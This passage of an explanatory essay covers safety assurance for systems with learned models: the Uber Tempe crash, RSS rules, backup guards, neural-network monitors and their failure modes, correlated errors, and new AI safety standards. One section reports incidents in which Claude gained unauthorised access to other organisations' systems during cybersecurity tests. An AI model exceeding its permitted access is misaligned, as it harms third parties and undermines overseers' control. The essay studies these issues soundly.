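Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into two parts. *Perception* turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby cars and people with their positions and speeds. *Action* uses this picture and some knowledge of how things move to choose what to do. Engineers can often guard the action part with conventional software, because braking distances and collision courses follow from physics. But the guard checks each plan against the picture, so a dangerous plan can pass every check if the picture is wrong.

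### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software classified her and predicted her path.

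| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
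| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away. At 44 mph it needed about 40 metres to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

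If a guard had checked the car's plan against this picture 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have approved the plan. The picture showed a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so continuing at 44 mph looked safe.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

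Learned models explain only part of this, because discarding an object's history and delaying the brakes were ordinary design decisions. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later made the software keep the history and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that methods for combining sensors have improved since then, but write that nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

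### Rules that need a true picture

The best-known guard for driving decisions is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) promise that a car following the rules will never cause a crash. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it.

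One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate b₂, while the car behind keeps accelerating at rate a for its reaction time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b₁. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

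Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The reaction time is half a second. The car behind can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 6, while the car in front brakes at 8. The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to use such a rule as a guard. The main controller drives while the gap is large enough, and a simple controller takes over when it isn't. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, following the rules is meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

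The original formula, however, compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can allow a distance at which they collide before stopping. If the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the one in front only at 4 m/s², the formula allows a distance of zero, although the car behind would hit the other during its own reaction time. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies this problem and adds a term to deal with it.

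The rules take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so they can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. They aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, yet say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to check the sensing. This is possible because two systems that each make a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours would both make one at the same time only about once in a billion hours, provided that their errors are independent.

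### A backup that uses no learning

One way to avoid the problem is to give the guard its own, much simpler model of its surroundings. Automatic emergency braking can use radar to measure the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, and brake if a collision is imminent. It doesn't have to distinguish a child from a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers can strongly assure such a system for a narrow job such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

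The Uber car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 ways Herzberg might have moved. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would very probably have given her a better chance. According to the NTSB, the companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Engineers could have solved both problems by designing the systems together.

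A crude backup leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite an analysis that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. Some hazards involve no collision, as when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

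False alarms are the other difficulty. Uber's fleet had driven its 11-mile test route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. A backup that raised one false alarm per 1,000 miles would have made about 560 emergency stops over those runs, each risking a rear-end collision. The main system must also avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention a more hopeful view, that a backup may not need to know which of the 37 kinds of crash is coming because a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve. This seems right for obstacles straight ahead. But if a car approaches from the side, the backup still has to detect the danger and choose between braking and swerving, and the wrong choice could cause the crash.

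### Monitors for neural networks

Engineers can instead keep the learned perception and add a monitor that estimates whether each of the network's answers is likely to be right. Since nobody has a full specification for recognising people, the monitor has to work from examples.

Bensalem and colleagues outline one design for a monitor. As a network processes an image, its inner layers reduce the image to a list of numbers called *features*. The developers record the features of many images, group similar sets of features, and draw a box around each group by setting a range for every feature. A box is positive if the network's answers for those images were right, and negative if they were wrong. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the image's features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. A cautious design would also reject an answer if the features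 fell outside every box.

The guarantee has two parts. For each box, the developers calculate a limit on the error rate that holds with high confidence. They then estimate how often the monitor will be able to place a future input in a box correctly. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the two into a single statement about the network's reliability.

They suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one way to calculate the limit for a box. With 99% confidence, the true error rate is at most

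observed error rate + √(4.6 / 2n)

where n is the number of sample images in the box. For 1,000 images without an error, the limit is 4.8%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the developers would need 2.3 million images. A method designed for samples without errors needs only about 4,600, but it needs them for every box, and they must be new images because the developers drew the boxes to fit the old ones. Rare situations, where the monitor matters most, will have the fewest images.

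Each limit is also an average over the inputs that usually fall in the box. Suppose one box contains thousands of images of the empty railway crossing on grey days. If a child in a grey coat lying on the track produces nearly the same features, the monitor will accept the answer "clear". Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than showing that failures are absent, which they consider infeasible in an uncertain environment.

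They also point out that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting every input. At the railway crossing, this would mean stopping every train. A useful evaluation therefore has to count what a monitor costs as well as what it prevents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures:

- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without the monitor.
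- Residual hazard is the safety that a perfect network would give minus the safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how much of its normal job the system no longer does because of the monitor.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the network causes without a monitor.

In one test, a simulated car approached a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran the test 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, glare and image noise. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and raised a false alarm on only 6.5% of images. But it prevented only half of the accidents. The car also spent 80% less time moving, partly because a single false alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

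Another test involved a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured on individual sites, but only about a third when measured on where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good site can leave the drone with only worse ones. Unlike a stopped train, a drone with no approved landing site isn't in a safe state.

Guerin and colleagues also tested two monitors on a network that classified CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness. Their figures imply that one monitor caught 57% of the network's errors but also rejected 45% of its right answers. The other caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the right answers, so rejecting images at random would have worked as well. They chose simple monitors to demonstrate their measures, and better ones surely exist. But the results show why a claim that a monitor "detects errors"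 is worth little unless we also know how often it raises false alarms and how it affects the whole system.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If no single learned model is good enough, two or three different ones might compensate for each other's errors. Software engineers had the same hope for conventional programs, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, the programs failed together significantly more often than if their failures had been independent.

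The explanation is again that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a network trained in a certain way fails on a given input. If two networks come from the same kind of training, the average chance that both fail is

E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value that independence would give. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much harder some inputs are than others. It is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. This variance is a special case of the covariance in the two-channel formula.

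The network at the railway crossing missed 118 obstacles per million, mostly because it missed 1% of those in fog. A second network with the same weaknesses would also do badly in fog, so both would miss the same obstacle about once in a million, even if their errors were independent within each kind of weather. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 72 million.

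The covariance can also be negative, as Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989. Suppose the second channel is a heat-sensing camera that also misses 118 obstacles per million, but all of them in clear weather, perhaps on hot days. The two channels then miss the same obstacle only about once in 850 million demands, which is less often than if their failures were independent. Choosing a sensor with different weaknesses may therefore be more useful than training another network on similar images.

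In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding agents, using various models and three programming languages. In a million tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to assume that the smallest circle containing three points always passes through all three.

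Combining programs still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times, while groups of three that voted on each answer failed 131 times. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which two good ones can outvote. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models made failures less correlated but improved reliability less than half as much as would be expected if the failures were independent. It also warns that a difference in vendor is weak evidence that two models fail independently, since the companies train on overlapping data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Upgrading both channels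 to the latest models could therefore leave each with fewer errors but make the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

Reliability depends on the strength of the individual programs as well as the correlation between their failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that a group of strong programs with highly correlated failures can be more reliable than a group of weak programs with independent failures.

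These measurements concern language models and the code they write, so the figures may not carry over to cameras and radar. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they doubt that anyone can show by how much, because confirming that joint failures are extremely rare would take too much testing. In their example, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Probably no one had trained or tested perception systems on such an event, so several different systems might all have failed.

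The engineers also have to combine the outputs. Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, but the software that combined their outputs kept changing its classification. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a method in which the system uses its current picture of its surroundings to predict what the sensors will detect next, and corrects the picture when the prediction is wrong. If a truck ahead vanishes from the camera image, the system would treat this as a prediction error and check whether something is hiding the truck, instead of just deleting the truck from its picture. Bloomfield and Rushby think this method could justify modest confidence, but not the strong confidence that the most critical systems need.

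### A guard for each set of conditions

A guard can also be simpler if it only has to work in narrow conditions. In the RSS example, the safe distance on a dry road was 22 metres. Allowing for ice under the rear car, which might reduce its braking rate to 2 m/s², increases that distance to about 96 metres. Few people would want a car that always kept so far back, even though it would be safe.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions called *micro-ODDs*. One region might be a flat, dry road, and another an icy hill. Each region has its own worst-case values, so engineers can prove that the car is safe as long as it has identified the right region. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the region correctly.

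Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each micro-ODD its own backup guard. In city traffic, the guard could be radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could be a camera with conventional image processing that looks further ahead and reduces the speed. This should make false alarms rarer and interventions gentler, but it requires a detector to select the right guard. They think this selection is fairly simple and might not need AI.

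That is plausible for conditions a car can measure or look up, such as speed, location or temperature, but less so for a construction zone that appeared overnight. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into such zones, so recognising them isn't always easy. A detector that missed one could select the wrong guard just when the main system was also likely to make a mistake.

### Eight ways to arrange the parts

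Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of these components. In the table, a *plan guard* is conventional software that checks planned actions against the output of learned perception, as RSS does. A *backup* is a conventional guard with its own simple sensing.

| | Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and action, no guard | No | Safety depends entirely on the learned models |
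| 2 | 1 plus a backup | Yes | The backup uses no learning, but it may miss hazards or brake too often |
| 3 | 1 plus a plan guard | No | The guard uses the same picture as the main system |
| 4 | 1 plus a plan guard and a backup | Yes | The backup provides the assurance, and the plan guard reduces how often it acts |
| 5 | 3, but the plan guard has a separate picture from different learned perception | No | Nothing checks either picture |
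| 6 | 3, but different perception systems contribute to one shared picture | Weakly | Differences between the systems give some confidence in the picture |
| 7 | 6 plus a backup | Yes | As in 4, with more reason to expect that the backup will seldom act |
| 8 | 7 with several backups and a detector that selects one | Yes, if they can assure the detector | Each backup suits its own micro-ODD |

Engineers can strongly assure a system only if it includes a backup that does not rely on learned perception. Otherwise, they can achieve at best weak assurance, which Bloomfield and Rushby associate with failure rates of around 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁹ for strong assurance.

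Learned layers are still useful in front of the backup. Like the limitation system in a nuclear plant, they only have to make the backup's interventions rare enough to be tolerable, not guarantee safety.

Suppose a self-driving car's main system risks a forward collision once in 1,000 hours, and a learned safety layer resolves nine out of ten of these situations gently. The backup then has to brake hard only once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 20 years for someone who drives 500 hours a year. The claim about the learned layer is modest enough for engineers to support by testing. If the layer handles about 45 realistic emergencies in a row, they can be 99% confident that it resolves at least nine in ten.

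The middle layer also reduces the risk of a crash. If the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the limit on the rate of forward collisions falls from one in a million hours to one in ten million. As with other guards, this calculation requires a backup that is probably perfect, not just one with a low pfd. Even a perfect backup can be relied on only for the job engineers have assured it to do. If that job is preventing forward collisions, protection against a car coming from the side still depends on learned perception.

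## What do the newer standards require of systems with learned models?

Where no conventional guard can cover every hazard, developers have to justify the learned model itself, at least in part. Standards bodies and regulators have been writing rules for this. The main documents require careful development, measured performance, a safety case, or some mixture of these, but none requires evidence that a learned model has no faults.

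### Why the older rules don't fit

Under the older standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. In the valve program, the requirement "open above 8 bar" traces to a single line of code. If the limit drops to 7 bar, a programmer edits that line and a reviewer can confirm that nothing else changed.

Nobody can identify which weights in the railway-crossing network implement "report a child on the track". If the developers add pictures of children in grey coats to the training data and retrain the network, most of its weights may change, and it may get worse at recognising something else. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that developers must therefore revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

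Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights, so a test on a single image can run nearly every line and reveal very little about the next image. In conventional software, the branches of the code roughly match the cases in the requirements, so an untested branch often points to a case the testers forgot. Most learned models lack this match, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety systems, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

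Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, still applies to learned models. The standard lists 83 methods for developing software. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of its verification and testing methods would remain usable if developers had no specification, or if nobody could understand the finished program. They gave "highly recommended" methods twice the weight of "recommended" ones.

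| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can understand the program | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians has both problems, so a method must work in both situations to apply to it. At most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can do so. These figures count methods, which may not be equally good at finding faults, but the loss is clearly large.

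Salay and Czarnecki also argue that training data cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, while training data contain only examples, and the dangerous cases are often the rarest.

### Which documents are in force?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, came out on 8 January 2024. As a technical report, it gives advice and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, Part 1 contains requirements for using AI within a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples and was a committee draft when its comment period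 closed on 11 April 2026.

For road vehicles, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system performing badly in fog. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for self-driving vehicles, first came out in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, led the work on it.

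In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposed rules. Its Concept Paper, Issue 02, from March 2024, is explicitly not definitive guidance. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The additions include *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and error) and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

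EASA's formal rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have also been writing a joint aviation standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EASA said in its 2024 paper that this work was under way and that it planned to use the result to fill gaps in its own guidance. The joint group was on the programme of an EASA conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025).

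The table compares four of these documents.

| Document | What should developers show? | Does it keep learned models out of critical functions? | Does it expect a guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Data and tests that cover each hazard, and a failure-rate target where proof is impossible | Not by a fixed limit, but it offers no adequate methods for some models | Recommends a protective architecture, such as a backup or a supervisor |
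| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety case for each project, using both numerical targets and other arguments | No | Treats protective architectures as one group of possible measures |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle, with indicators to track in service | No | Leaves the design to the maker, who must justify it |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | That developers have corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model reaches a specified performance | Yes, at first | Asks for extra protection if too much risk remains |

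EASA's "learning assurance" combines two approaches that the older standards kept apart. Developers must find and correct errors in the learning process, such as wrong labels, just as they must correct errors in conventional software. They must also show that the trained model meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". DO-178B, by contrast, attached no failure rate to its software levels.

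### Where a guard changes the category

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which the report describes. For Class III, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk enough.

A separate scale describes how the system uses the technology. At level A1, the technology makes automatic decisions in a safety system. At level C, it is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, it is separated well enough that it can't affect safety, and existing standards are sufficient for every class of technology.

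In the chemical plant, a learned model and a conventional guard can each open the relief valve. If the safety case relies only on the guard, the model merely makes demands on the guard less frequent, which seems to put the model at level C. But if the engineers multiply the model's probability of failure on demand (pfd) by the guard's probability of imperfection, as Littlewood and Rushby do, they are relying on the model to reduce risk. The model would probably be at level A1, and they would need much more evidence about it.

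Morikawa and Matsubara similarly conclude that the older standards let developers treat the learned component as not safety-related if a monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor then takes on the safety level that the component would have had.

TR 5469 favours a robust architecture over improving only the model. However, it also notes that if a supervisor guarding the model allows only a narrow range of outputs, the system behaves much like the supervisor and the model adds little.

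### A runway detector under EASA's guidance

Suppose a company develops a network that finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot how to line up with it. EASA's paper has a use case on a visual landing system, developed with the company Daedalean. The steps below follow EASA's guidance, but the numbers and design choices are invented.

The company first defines the network's job and the pilot's role. The system is Level 1 AI, "assistance to human", if the pilot makes every decision and flies the aircraft. It is Level 2 if it can steer while the pilot supervises and can override it.

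A safety assessment then determines what harm a wrong answer could cause. If pilots relied on the network alone to land in cloud, an error could destroy the aircraft, so the network would need assurance Level A. EASA will not initially accept a learned component that contains items at Level A or B. For *unsupervised learning*, in which the training data have no labels, it will initially accept only Level D. The company might therefore restrict the network to clear weather, when the pilot can see the runway and an error would be less serious.

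EASA also forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside the learned component. This doesn't seem to rule out the older arrangement of a Level C main channel with a separate Level A monitor, although the paper's short passage on these limits doesn't discuss it.

Next, the company defines the network's operational design domain (ODD), for example daylight approaches to paved runways from less than five kilometres away. The data must be correct, complete (covering the whole ODD) and representative (matching the proportions of real use). A collection with only three pictures of snowy runways might be representative of a mild climate but still have far too few to show how the network handles snow.

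Suppose the network is allowed to misplace the runway in at most one image in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, about 4,600 independent test images without an error would give 99% confidence that the network meets this target. If the company wants the same confidence for each combination of four kinds of light, five levels of visibility and ten types of runway, it needs 200 times as many images, or 920,000. A hundred frames from one landing also provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

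The company must show that the network performs well on images it has never seen and stays reliable in all foreseeable conditions. It must also give the pilot clear and timely information about the network's output. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, in which case they may need to reduce the remaining risk in another way. Here a conventional program could compare the network's answer with the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's satellite navigation, and remove the guidance if they disagreed. This check works because runways have fixed positions that can be stored in a database, so it could not be used for pedestrians.

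Once the system is in service, recorded data help the company monitor safety and help investigators study accidents. The company also has to detect changes that could make the images differ from the training data, such as new lights at an airport or a change of camera.

### What have regulators accepted so far?

Permission to use a learned model depends heavily on the industry. Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. In a September 2026 paper, EASA described AI as "moving from research and experimentation into practical aviation applications". The paper's examples are mostly aids for pilots, controllers and maintenance staff, and it doesn't name any approved product. Until the new rules take effect, EASA can refer to its guidance in individual certification projects.

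At an EASA conference that month, developers demonstrated ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. Ryan reports that one helps a crew compare options in flight, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. Selection for the event was not an approval to fly.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned advice on AI before most of these documents existed. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) suggests uses such as robots that clean up old sites and software that warns operators when safety systems are under stress. It advises on how to regulate such systems but does not approve any. It concludes that ONR's principles are sound but that the detailed guidance would need interpretation.

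ONR normally requires two kinds of evidence for safety software. The first is "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. The second is a set of independent checks, including a "searching analysis" of the finished system. The advisers asked which tools could provide such an analysis for a learned model with a vast number of possible inputs. They also questioned what it would mean for a plant's operator to understand the model. Explaining why a model gave an answer is different from predicting its next answer, and in 2021 the advisers considered neither feasible for most commercial AI products.

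None of the documents in the table is specific to railways, but the makers of the crossing network could start from TR 5469, which isn't tied to one industry. Developers sometimes use learned models even when no standard covers them. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that some high-assurance systems already used neural networks.

### Has process replaced perfection?

One criticism of the newer documents is that they keep the older standards' procedures without the belief that made them useful. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed that each extra objective in DO-178C increases confidence in the same claim, that the software has no critical faults. If nobody believes a network is free of critical faults, it is unclear how much safety another review of its training data adds.

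ONR's advisers complain of a related weakness in existing standards, the lack of theories connecting the recommended techniques to the properties that matter, such as reliability. Experts on standards committees rely on their experience of which techniques have been used in good systems. The advisers write that it is difficult to develop an equivalent set of techniques for AI without a record of that reasoning. They also ask how a production process can be excellent if its products are not.

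Two newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469, concede part of this. ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. It instead calls for a separate safety case for each project, which developers must re-examine periodically while the vehicles are in use. TR 5469 accepts that tests of learned models are not always complete, but argues that analysing how developers built a model can still reduce the risk of unwanted behaviour. Neither document claims that good development makes a model perfect.

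This reply is reasonable where developers can also measure the result. Level C, the highest that EASA would initially accept, is for failures that aviation rules allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. Starting from a uniform prior, about 460,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure would give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that, and 100 simulators could complete those hours in a little over six months. If the process were less effective than hoped, the tests would probably reveal it.

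At Level A, the same calculation gives 4.6 billion hours of testing. Assessors accept conventional software without most of that testing because they have a strong prior belief that it has no faults. The newer documents describe many ways to improve a learned model, but they don't provide a basis for believing it has no faults. EASA plans to revisit its limit as experience grows, but even ten million hours of good service at Level C would barely test a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

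## Does the argument hold for general-purpose language models?

The runway detector has one job, so its makers can work out what happens when it does that job badly. But people use a single general-purpose language model to write software, draft letters, plan experiments and interpret blood tests, and its developers discover many of these uses only after release.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. The table applies them to the valve program and to a language model.

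| Step | Valve program | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | One tank, its pumps and a sensor | Almost any home or workplace |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the pressure from staying above 8 bar | Help with whatever the user asks |
| 3. List the hazards | The tank bursts | They depend on the use |
| 4. Set safety requirements and tolerable failure rates | Open the valve on every demand, with a stated pfd | Impossible without the list of hazards |
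| 5. Confirm that the requirements deal with the hazards | Engineers compare them with the tank's strength | Possible only for a particular use |
| 6. Specify how the system works | A few lines of design | Developers can describe the training, but not how the trained model works |
| 7. Verify the system | Reviews, tests and perhaps a proof | Tests on examples, or checks at runtime |
| 8. Argue that all this is enough | A short safety case | A safety case with gaps at most of the earlier steps |

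Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any learned model. A general-purpose model makes the first five hard as well, and whoever builds a product on it has to do them. Bloomfield and Rushby trace aircraft makers' failures to these first five steps, as with the 737 MAX, and say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a mistake in step 7.

A narrow purpose makes the hazards easier to list. A product that gives medical advice never needs to discuss chemical weapons, so its makers can block the subject. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding other hazards by imagining a careless or malicious person in the same role. They think Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users took less than a day to teach it to post racist messages.

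Some hazards don't involve a failure. A model that correctly explains how to make a biological weapon has done what the user asked.

### Perfection without a specification

Anyone who claims that software is perfect has to specify where it will run and which failures count as critical. Nobody can fully do either for a general-purpose model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the usual standard of correctness for such models as "I know it when I see it".

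An assessor could instead define perfection broadly, as never contributing to serious harm, no matter who uses the model or why. The claim that a language model meets this definition is fairly clear but almost certainly false, because people keep finding ways around these models' safeguards.

The railway camera in its sealed housing was well protected against adversarial examples because nobody could show it an altered image. Anyone can type any text into a public language model, so any prompt an attacker invents is one the model could face in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that training can't remove all the bad answers, because these come from "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Bensalem and colleagues' argument against perfection therefore seems stronger for these models than for image classifiers, at least where people agree on what counts as a critical failure.

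### One set of incidents, two failure rates

A measured failure rate depends on the operational profile, and a general-purpose model has no stable one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate can vary with the profile. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

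The first search gives one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the second gives one per 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they describe nearly the same incidents.

Neither rate measures how often the model fails in ordinary use. Most of the transcripts came from tests and training. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. The higher rate may better predict failures in hacking tasks with internet access, and the lower rate may better predict failures in other tasks. But a customer who gives the model a new tool creates an operational profile that neither search covered.

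The model may also change after it is tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when the provider updates it. After an update, the company's earlier test results describe a model that its customers no longer use.

Benchmarks don't solve this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests. Benchmark designers often choose questions because they are difficult, or because they are easy to mark, instead of drawing them at random from real use.

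### Outputs that a simple program can check

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They would have regulators assess the whole system in its setting and require external checks on the model. These checks work best when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it.

Suppose the chemical plant uses a language model to write next month's maintenance schedule. Every relief valve must be inspected, no tank may have both of its valves out of service on the same day, and no technician may work more than eight hours a day. Finding a good schedule for hundreds of valves is difficult, but a program of perhaps 50 lines can check whether a schedule follows these rules.

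If the model breaks a rule in 20% of its schedules, the checker rejects those and the model generates new ones. The chance of five bad schedules in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if the attempts are independent. If the model consistently misapplies a rule, all five may fail. The engineers then have to write the schedule themselves, but the plant still loses only time.

An unsafe schedule can get through only if the checker is imperfect. A cautious assessor wouldn't multiply the probability of imperfection by 20%, because repeated attempts give the model more chances to produce an unsafe schedule that the checker wrongly accepts. But even if the model always produces such a schedule, a checker with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect limits the risk of accepting any unsafe schedule to one in 1,000, whether it checks one schedule or ten thousand.

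The assessor doesn't need an operational profile for this claim, because a perfect checker rejects every schedule that breaks the rules, whatever requests come from the plant. Nobody has to understand the model either, just as nobody has to understand an AI that writes proofs for a proof checker.

The rules still have to be right. If two tanks share a drain pipe and nobody wrote a rule about it, the checker will accept a schedule that closes off both. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a model may propose a design so original that the checking tool can't analyse it. Their example is an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might not be able to handle.

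### Advice that is hard to check

Suppose a patient with chest pain asks a medical product whether to go to hospital or wait until morning. The right answer may depend on something the patient didn't mention, and doctors may disagree about what it is, so no 50-line program can decide whether the advice is safe.

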